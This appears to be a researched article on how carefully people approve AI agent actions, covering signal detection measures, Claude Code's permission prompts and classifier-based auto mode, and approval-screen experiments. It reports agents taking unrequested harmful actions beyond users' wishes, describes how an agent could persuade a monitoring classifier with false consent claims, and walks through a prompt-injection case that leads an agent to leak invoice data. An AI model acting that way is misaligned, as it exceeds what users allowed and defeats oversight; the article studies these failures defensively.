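# How devices and interface design affect the care with which people approve actions proposed by AI

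## What a careful approval is and how to measure it

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that does a job by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, deleting files or moving money. Companies that build agents often make them stop and ask a person for permission before some of these actions. That person's answer may be the last check before the action takes effect. How well that check works depends partly on the person and partly on the device and the screen on which the question appears.

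Suppose a small firm has an agent that handles its bills. The agent finds an emailed invoice for $2,000 from a paper supplier, fills in a bank transfer and shows the firm's bookkeeper an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The invoice may be genuine, or a fraudster may have copied the supplier's letterhead and put in his own account number, in which case the proposal is harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all proposals that are harmful.

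The bookkeeper can find out by comparing the account number with the one on last year's invoices. The time and effort this takes is the *verification cost*. She can also look at the *action trace*, the on-screen record of the agent's steps (opened the email, read the attachment, filled in the form). The *interface flow* is the order of screens and steps that leads her to a decision. For example, the account number may be next to the Allow button or on a second page that she has to open. A *default* is the option that is already selected, or what happens if she changes nothing. If Allow is preselected, pressing Enter pays the bill.

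By the fortieth invoice of the month, the bookkeeper may barely notice the prompt. This is *habituation*, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated message. AI companies call careless approval after many prompts *approval fatigue*, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes it as the point where users "stop paying close attention to what they are approving". *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It doesn't require repetition, so the bookkeeper could show it on the first invoice just because she thinks the agent is good at its job.

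Screen size, interface flow, distractions, and defaults could plausibly change how carefully she looks. Testing whether they do requires a measure of care.

### Why the approval rate proves little

The share of prompts a person approves is a poor measure of how carefully they review them. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only that one and has an approval rate of 99.9%, but so does someone who refuses one prompt at random and almost certainly approves the harmful one. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve more than 90% of prompts, a rate that fits attentive and inattentive users about equally well unless we know what they were approving.

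How busy reviewers are is also a weak measure of care. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents' work on code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but none of their checks turned up the specific evidence that would reveal a hidden bug. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. A correct final result is also weak evidence of careful review, since the agent may have made no mistake.

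Measuring careful approval requires two rates together. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses (the rest, which she approves, is the *unsafe approval rate*). The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless proposals that she approves. A reviewer can maximize the detection rate just by refusing everything, or the legitimate approval rate just by approving everything.

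Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a stark example, though their reviewers were five language models and not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, with the evidence always on display. Pooled across the models, the detection rate was 99.3% without an action trace and 100% with the most detailed trace. Meanwhile the model most affected by the traces went from refusing 58% of the correct recommendations to refusing 96% of them. Judged by detection alone, it was a superb reviewer. (Whether a longer trace would make a bookkeeper more suspicious is a separate question, which an experiment on models can't settle.)

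### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks where a person has to decide whether something is there, combines the two rates in one number. Canfield and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, applied it to people judging phishing emails, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of AI systems as a task of the same kind. The number is sensitivity, written d′:

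d′ = z(share of harmful proposals refused) − z(share of harmless proposals refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. In the model behind the formula, every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impressions from harmful and harmless proposals form two overlapping bell curves, with harmful proposals giving stronger impressions on average, and d′ is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold. The position of that threshold is her *criterion*, and it reflects her general readiness to refuse.

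A reviewer who refuses 50% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, she might refuse 80% of the harmful ones and 21% of the harmless ones, and her d′ would be the same. The table gives rounded figures for some invented reviewers at a base rate of 1 harmful proposal in 1,000.

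| Reviewer | Detection rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 79% | about 1.64 | 79% |
| Middling | 50% | 95% | about 1.64 | 95% |
| Lenient | 25% | 99% | about 1.64 | 99% |
| Refuses 1 prompt in 1,000 at random | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0 | 99.9% |

The first three reviewers are equally able, and which one a firm should prefer depends on how much a fraud costs it compared with wrongly refusing a bill. The reviewer with no ability has the highest approval rate in the table.

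Some researchers count acceptances instead of refusals. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, defines a hit as accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Counting either one gives the same d′ for the same decisions, because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

*It's the deceiver and the receiver* shows both parts in an experiment on sorting email. Participants trashed 66% of the phishing messages and 22% of the genuine ones. If only trashing counts as refusal, those averages give a d′ of about 1.2. Accuracy on the phishing messages correlated negatively (−0.29) with accuracy on the genuine ones, so some of the people who looked good at catching phishing were just more inclined to trash email.

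### When reading a prompt pays

So far this treats more care as better. But care takes time, and reading a prompt is worth the time only when

base rate × loss × gain in detection > cost of the time

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 bills is fraudulent and that reading a bill properly raises the chance of detecting fraud by 50 percentage points. Reading takes 30 seconds of the bookkeeper's time, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. If a fraudulent payment loses $2,000, the expected gain from reading is $1, so she should read the bill. If it loses $500, the expected gain is $0.25, so she should approve the bill without reading it properly. The break-even loss is $1,000, or somewhat more after counting the genuine bills that a careful reader refuses by mistake.

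Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore computer security advice are behaving rationally, because following it can take more time than it saves. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, advice against it wastes time overall once it takes more than 0.98 seconds of each user's day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who review code written by agents, saying that a reviewer who skims is weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. It also describes research in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort, or when the consequences of an error became more salient.

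The weak point of this calculation is its inputs. Herley complained that there was little data on how often attacks happen and how bad they are, and the bookkeeper likewise doesn't know her agent's base rate of errors. If she guesses too low, she will read too little and think she is being efficient.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this last mistake, and also how long a person should check for. In the model, the time to find an error that is really there is random, with an exponential distribution. Checking starts to pay once the AI's error rate exceeds a threshold:

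threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

If looking for an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600, checking saves time only when the chance of an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. At the bookkeeper's rate of 1 in 1,000, checking would save time only if the average search took less than about 35 seconds. This is a decent argument for putting the account number next to the Allow button, where people can check it quickly.

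When the agent's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who knows that rate checks for longer if the agent is worse. The extra checking exactly offsets the extra errors, so errors slip through at the threshold rate however good the agent is. A better agent therefore saves her time but leaves the firm with as many errors as before, until the agent is good enough not to check. Lowering the verification cost does reduce the errors. If she instead thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does, and its error rate is high enough that she still checks something, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted.

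The exact cancelling depends on the exponential assumption, and Lijo reports that it fails under other detection curves. The finding that over-trust makes people faster but worse at reviewing holds regardless of the curve. However, Lijo's only experiment used AI reviewers, so all of this remains a prediction for people.

The sums above count the whole loss, whoever bears it, but Lijo remarks that the loss from a missed error often falls on someone other than the approver. Suppose the bookkeeper feels only a tenth of the $2,000 loss, as embarrassment or a worse review, but all of the thirty seconds spent reading, because other work is waiting. Reading then has an expected benefit to her of $0.10 and takes $0.50 worth of her time, so she will skip it even though the firm would gain from it. Herley found the same split in online banking. Banks absorbed almost all the losses from fraud, and US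 rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if he reported the loss within two days, so customers had little reason to study web addresses.

Paying a reviewer for accuracy gets harder as the agent improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which generalises a result Bastani and Cachon published in 2025, shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping a reviewer's effort above zero grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This is because her effort can change the result only when the AI has made an error. If errors become half as common, the same effort raises measured accuracy half as much, so a bonus has to double to motivate the same effort.

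### People miss rare targets more often

Experiments on visual search suggest that the gain in detection depends on the base rate, although the calculation above treated the gain as fixed. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial version of baggage screening. People had to say whether a picture of overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background included a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

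Later researchers have found the effect in many other search tasks, including reading mammograms and looking for skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and US airport screeners among the professionals who show it. The effect also appeared in a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, where attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

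The evidence nearest to a rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. Players spotted items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may be due to how they looked.

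However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

When targets are rare, people seem mostly to become more willing to say that nothing is there, rather than worse at seeing the targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets moved the criterion towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift, while the change in sensitivity (0.13) was indistinguishable from zero. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true figure may well be lower. In the table, a reviewer who rarely meets a harmful prompt moves from the middling row towards the lenient one.

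The cost-benefit calculation justifies part of that decline, since a rarer harm warrants less suspicion. But people don't seem to adjust fully for the stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards were unequal, though a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and in some applied tasks the effect appeared only with such feedback. Nobody tells the bookkeeper whether her decisions were right, but she does see bill after bill go through without trouble. That may teach her much the same thing, though this is a guess.

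A newer and rather different explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or about something else. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target often added little to the explanation of misses. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains everything, and searching for a letter is very different from checking an invoice. But if they are even partly right, rare harm and distraction are less separate problems than they appear.

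The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones. These bursts also raised false alarms.

Approvals are hard to measure when harmful proposals are rare. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a researcher would need about 20,000 proposals to collect 20 harmful ones, so experimenters plant harmful proposals at far higher rates. Detection rates in these experiments are probably higher than in everyday use.

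### Automation bias

Unlike these visual searches, an approval prompt suggests an answer, because the agent has already decided that the payment should go ahead. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of how people respond to a machine's recommendation. They define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on that recommendation, and describe it as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration. Habituation, which experiments with repeated security warnings have measured, would further reduce the bookkeeper's care.

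*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors rather than of scans, a clinician could have a high figure and still make fewer mistakes with the AI than without it.

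## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code works in a terminal (a window for typed commands) or in a code editor. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a failing test, in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands until the job is finished. A shell command is a text instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a database. Anthropic has published figures on how people answer the approval prompts for these actions, and in August 2026 it began replacing most of the prompts with an automated check.

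### What the agent asks

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing a file or running most shell commands. It doesn't ask before reading files or running commands that can't change anything, such as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents. The developer can allow the action once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, that last choice applies until the end of the session for file edits, but it is permanent for a shell command in that project, so a hasty approval can still be in effect months later. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything it would allow.

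For shell commands, "don't ask again" saves an *allow-rule*, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Developers can also write these rules, using an asterisk to stand for any text. `Bash(git commit *)` covers commands that save a version of the code (Bash is a common shell). `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that starts with `python`. This rule is broader than it looks, because one line of Python, a programming language, can delete a folder or upload a file of passwords. Other rules force a prompt or block a command outright, and a blocking rule overrides an allow-rule.

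Allow-rules add to a *permission mode*, which sets what generally runs without a prompt. The table lists the main modes, simplified from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running commands that can't change anything |
| Accept edits | The same, plus editing, moving and deleting files in the project folder |
| Plan | Reading and research, with no edits until the developer approves a plan |
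| Auto | Nearly everything, if an automated check lets it through |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check |

A developer has to enable bypass mode when starting Claude Code, for example with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The first time only, a dialog asks the developer to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. A few prompts still appear in this mode, such as the one before deleting the user's home folder. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside an isolated environment where the agent can't damage the rest of the machine.

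Developers in Manual mode make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If each prompt took the thirty seconds that the bookkeeper needed for an invoice, a hundred would take fifty minutes.

### Approval rates and rejected plans

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97%. It gives no period or sample size for either number, so the increase might mean that users had become more careless, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic counted differently.

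Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This weakens the inference, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if harmful commands were rare. Most of the 3% of refusals may also have been for harmless commands that the developer didn't want for some other reason.

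Anthropic's better evidence comes from comparing permission prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept whatever Claude Code shows them.

People reject plans over preference as well as danger. The plan may be too ambitious, rely on a tool they dislike, or misread what they asked for. The refusal option in the plan dialog is "No, keep planning", and choosing it lets the developer tell Claude what to change, so much of the 39% may be ordinary editing. A command is usually a small step in work the developer has already requested, which leaves less to disagree with. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that developers review plans thirteen times as carefully as commands.

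Plans are also easier to review. They're written in prose and arrive at a natural pause, whereas a command may be a long string of abbreviations that appears while the developer is thinking about something else. People might well be more careful with plans as a result, but the rejection rates don't distinguish greater care from preference. To separate the two, a researcher would have to put the same harmful step in a plan and in a command prompt, and compare how often people notice it.

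### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users have removed some of the prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice".

Those last two figures could be shares of all terminal users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of users had a very broad rule. Either way, many users had one, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

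Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts both people who turned off every check and people who only stopped prompts for one harmless test command. A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode.

These choices also affect the 97% approval rate, which covers only the prompts that people still saw. A developer who has broadly allowed Python commands never gets the chance to refuse one, and a session in bypass mode adds almost no prompts to the count.

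*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the general direction of the work instead of vetting each command, so turning off prompts doesn't necessarily mean giving up oversight. But this approach may not catch as many harmful actions, and an interruption comes too late if the command has already deleted something.

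### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. File reads and most edits inside the project skip it. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason: an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. (A human reviewer has no such protection, since the agent's explanation is often the easiest thing on the screen to read.)

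The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material with more reasoning and often allows the action. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for permission.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

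In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode doesn't monitor file edits.

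Anthropic said that whether 17% is good enough depends on the alternative. It described auto mode as a large improvement for someone in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In March, Anthropic presented auto mode mainly as a replacement for having no checks. Justifying it as everyone's default required evidence about how people in Manual mode behave.

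### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

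The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
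| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Combining human review with the automated check would have helped little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who knew that a classifier had already screened the obvious cases might become either more selective or more complacent.

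Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation and fits experiments on repeated browser warnings. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random, so the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start who would have missed the command at any point. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

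Even before they had seen many prompts, about 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Habituation within the session can't explain most of these approvals. The testers may have already formed the habit in other software, trusted the agent too much, or failed to understand the command.

The testers may also have understood it and not cared, since neither the code nor the project was theirs. They had almost nothing to lose from a wrong approval, so they had little reason to spend thirty seconds reading a prompt. A developer whose own database is at risk has a much better reason to look. This is probably the most serious objection to treating 13.6% as the detection rate for ordinary users.

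Other features of the study would tend to raise the catch rate. People who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual. One harmful prompt per session is also presumably far more than most developers ever see, and people are more likely to miss harmful prompts when they are rare. The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but developers would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did for manual review to match auto mode.

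The other major gap is the legitimate approval rate. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", but it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Without those figures, nobody can calculate d′ for either manual review or auto mode.

The missing numbers probably wouldn't change the result. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, like Claude Code users in general, their d′ would be about 0.8. To have a d′ that low while catching 89% of dangerous commands, auto mode would have to block about 67% of harmless ones. If the testers refused only 0.1% of harmless commands, their d′ would be about 2.0, and auto mode would still have to block 22% to do no better. In the March test on employees' sessions, it blocked 0.4%. That test used an earlier version of auto mode on different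 tasks, but 22% is more than fifty times as high.

The choice of commands deserves more suspicion. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in people letting it run for longer. In the same announcement, it says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This interest matters because Anthropic chose the test, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether a typical developer would have recognised them as dangerous. A blatantly dangerous command unrelated to the user's request is also easy for the classifier to catch, because it compares actions with requests.

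This is fairly strong evidence that people clicking through prompts in someone else's project catch very few dangerous commands and that an automated check catches many more of the obvious ones. It is much weaker evidence about developers who deliberately slow down before touching a live system.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use, where the stakes are real. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change to local files, 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company.

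Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

This comparison is observational, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still an optional preview at the time, so the people who used it had chosen to, and they may have chosen it for safer work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, includes one from Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. He says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a serious accident is possible, and manual review could look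 more dangerous even if it were the safer method.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Hypothetically, it might have flagged 2% of manual sessions and 5% of auto sessions. In that case, about 12.6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 12 of every 10,000 auto sessions would have included serious unrequested harm, which are nearly equal rates.

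The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto sessions include more actions, they have more chances to go wrong, so a lower rate of harm per session would be more impressive. Randomly assigning new users to a default mode and counting serious harm in all of their sessions would give better evidence.

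### Changing the default

Auto mode went from a preview to the default for many Claude Code users in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for Team customers, and it became available to everyone on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API or other companies' cloud platforms still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change this within about a month.

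The switch to auto mode as the default took longer than planned. In late September, Anthropic still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise and API users. On October 22, it said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. By early December, according to Anthropic's updated *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive terminal and editor sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting specified another mode.

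OpenAI has built a similar system for its coding agent Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A separate agent decides whether to allow actions that would leave a restricted area. It approves about 99% of them, and the system reduces stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

A new default mostly affects people who have never changed the setting, and in Claude Code those are largely the people who were in Manual mode. Developers who had saved a different starting mode, including bypass, kept it, and Claude Code showed them one prompt offering to switch. So the users with the least protection had to choose to get more, while users who had been answering prompts moved to auto mode unless they objected. For the second group, the change is an improvement only if they were reviewing badly, so the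 case for it depends heavily on the tester study.

Auto mode gives some protection to users with broad allow-rules. It suspends any rule that would let arbitrary code run, such as the one for Python, and sends those commands to the classifier. It restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

The prompts also lead people towards auto mode. In recent versions, the prompt for a Bash command can include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and ends most later prompts. When Claude presents a plan, the options include "Yes, and use auto mode". An obvious worry is that people may judge an action less carefully when the same prompt offers a way to avoid most later prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happens, or how many people choose these options.

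In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic that "confirmation fatigue is real" and thought auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He was especially worried about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on whether a person or a classifier judges an action correctly.

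Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk, and still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). Kunsman follows much the same rule. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all of his coding but approves actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. These accounts are marketing and include no data on how many mistakes the engineers catch.

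This advice asks people to review the most dangerous work, which seems odd if they catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the tester study. The advice makes sense if testers missed commands mostly because approving them had become routine and little was at stake. Someone who switches to Manual mode before changing a live database has a particular danger in mind and something to lose. The advice makes less sense if many testers couldn't tell that the command was dangerous. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

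Auto mode might also make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously, because a larger share of them would involve harmful commands. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is harmful and that the classifier blocks 89% of harmful commands and 0.4% of harmless ones. About 18% of the commands it blocks would then be harmful, compared with 0.1% of all commands. Most blocked commands never reach a person, because Claude finds another approach, but a person who does get a prompt after repeated blocks has far more reason to read it. But they may not have been following the work. Zhou says he usually has three or four sessions running in parallel and checks in when he needs to.

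Anthropic has kept human approval for some other products. Claude Duet, an assistant announced on October 21, works in the background on a user's email, documents and business software. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, the assistant waits for the user's approval before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting a file. It won't trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if the user approves.

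## Experiments on what an approval screen shows

The testers in Anthropic's study all answered Claude Code's ordinary prompts, so the study can't show whether a better prompt would have helped. Other experiments published in 2026 varied what people saw, or what they had to do before they saw it.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agents in real use and found that 15 of them ask for approval while they work. Most of the prompts show little more than a raw command on a single line, which can be easy to read without revealing what the command will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and 31 of them involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

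### A harmless step in a forbidden job

A prompt can also hide the harm even when it describes the next step clearly. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies individual rows from the invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

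Sending the file would give the auditor exactly what the user said to withhold. But the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who checks only these things would find nothing wrong.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. Someone who approves a local violation may have been careless, but even a careful reviewer can't detect a cumulative one if the screen shows only the last step.

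### Four screens for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's proposals, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the proposals were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and some were 12 steps long.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. Another added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also quoted the user's restriction and listed all the events so far in time order. The consequence screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, showed the same facts as the log screen but arranged them around what approval would do. In the invoice job, a statement just above the buttons traced the attachment back to the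 raw invoice rows and explained that approving would send it to the auditor. The screen did not state whether this would break the user's restriction.

The table shows the results, with d′ calculated from the pooled counts.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
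| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence screen.

The log screen added both the restriction and the history, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters because quoting a restriction takes one line, while a log may take a page. The volunteers were also applying a restriction someone else had written. A real user may well remember her own, in which case quoting it would help her less.

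Rearranging the facts is the more original idea, but there is only weak evidence that it reduces unsafe approvals. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjusting for the kind of job, its length and the order of the decisions. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their model) runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

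The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen, and each saw six harmful proposals. One person who approved everything would have added 5 points to a screen's unsafe approval rate. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the study (publish their analysis plan before collecting data), and they describe the results as exploratory. They also don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random.

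The best-supported benefit of rearranging was speed. People took about five seconds less with the consequence screen than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They also scored higher on comprehension (81.7% against 76.7%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Both of the fuller screens took more effort to use. On a standard workload questionnaire, people scored the log at 44.3 and the consequence screen at 43.0, compared with 27.3 for the short description. People may tolerate the extra effort for 12 decisions in a 20-minute session, but a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day might stop reading them.

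### Better judgement or more suspicion

People with the fuller screens also approved fewer legitimate proposals, so some of the improvement might just be suspicion. With the short description, reviewers refused 45.0% of harmful proposals and 8.3% of harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%. The calculation for each is:

short description: d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

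consequence screen: d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.701 − (−1.073) ≈ 1.77

By this measure, the reviewers became better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones. They also refused more proposals of both kinds, 108 of 240 in total instead of 64.

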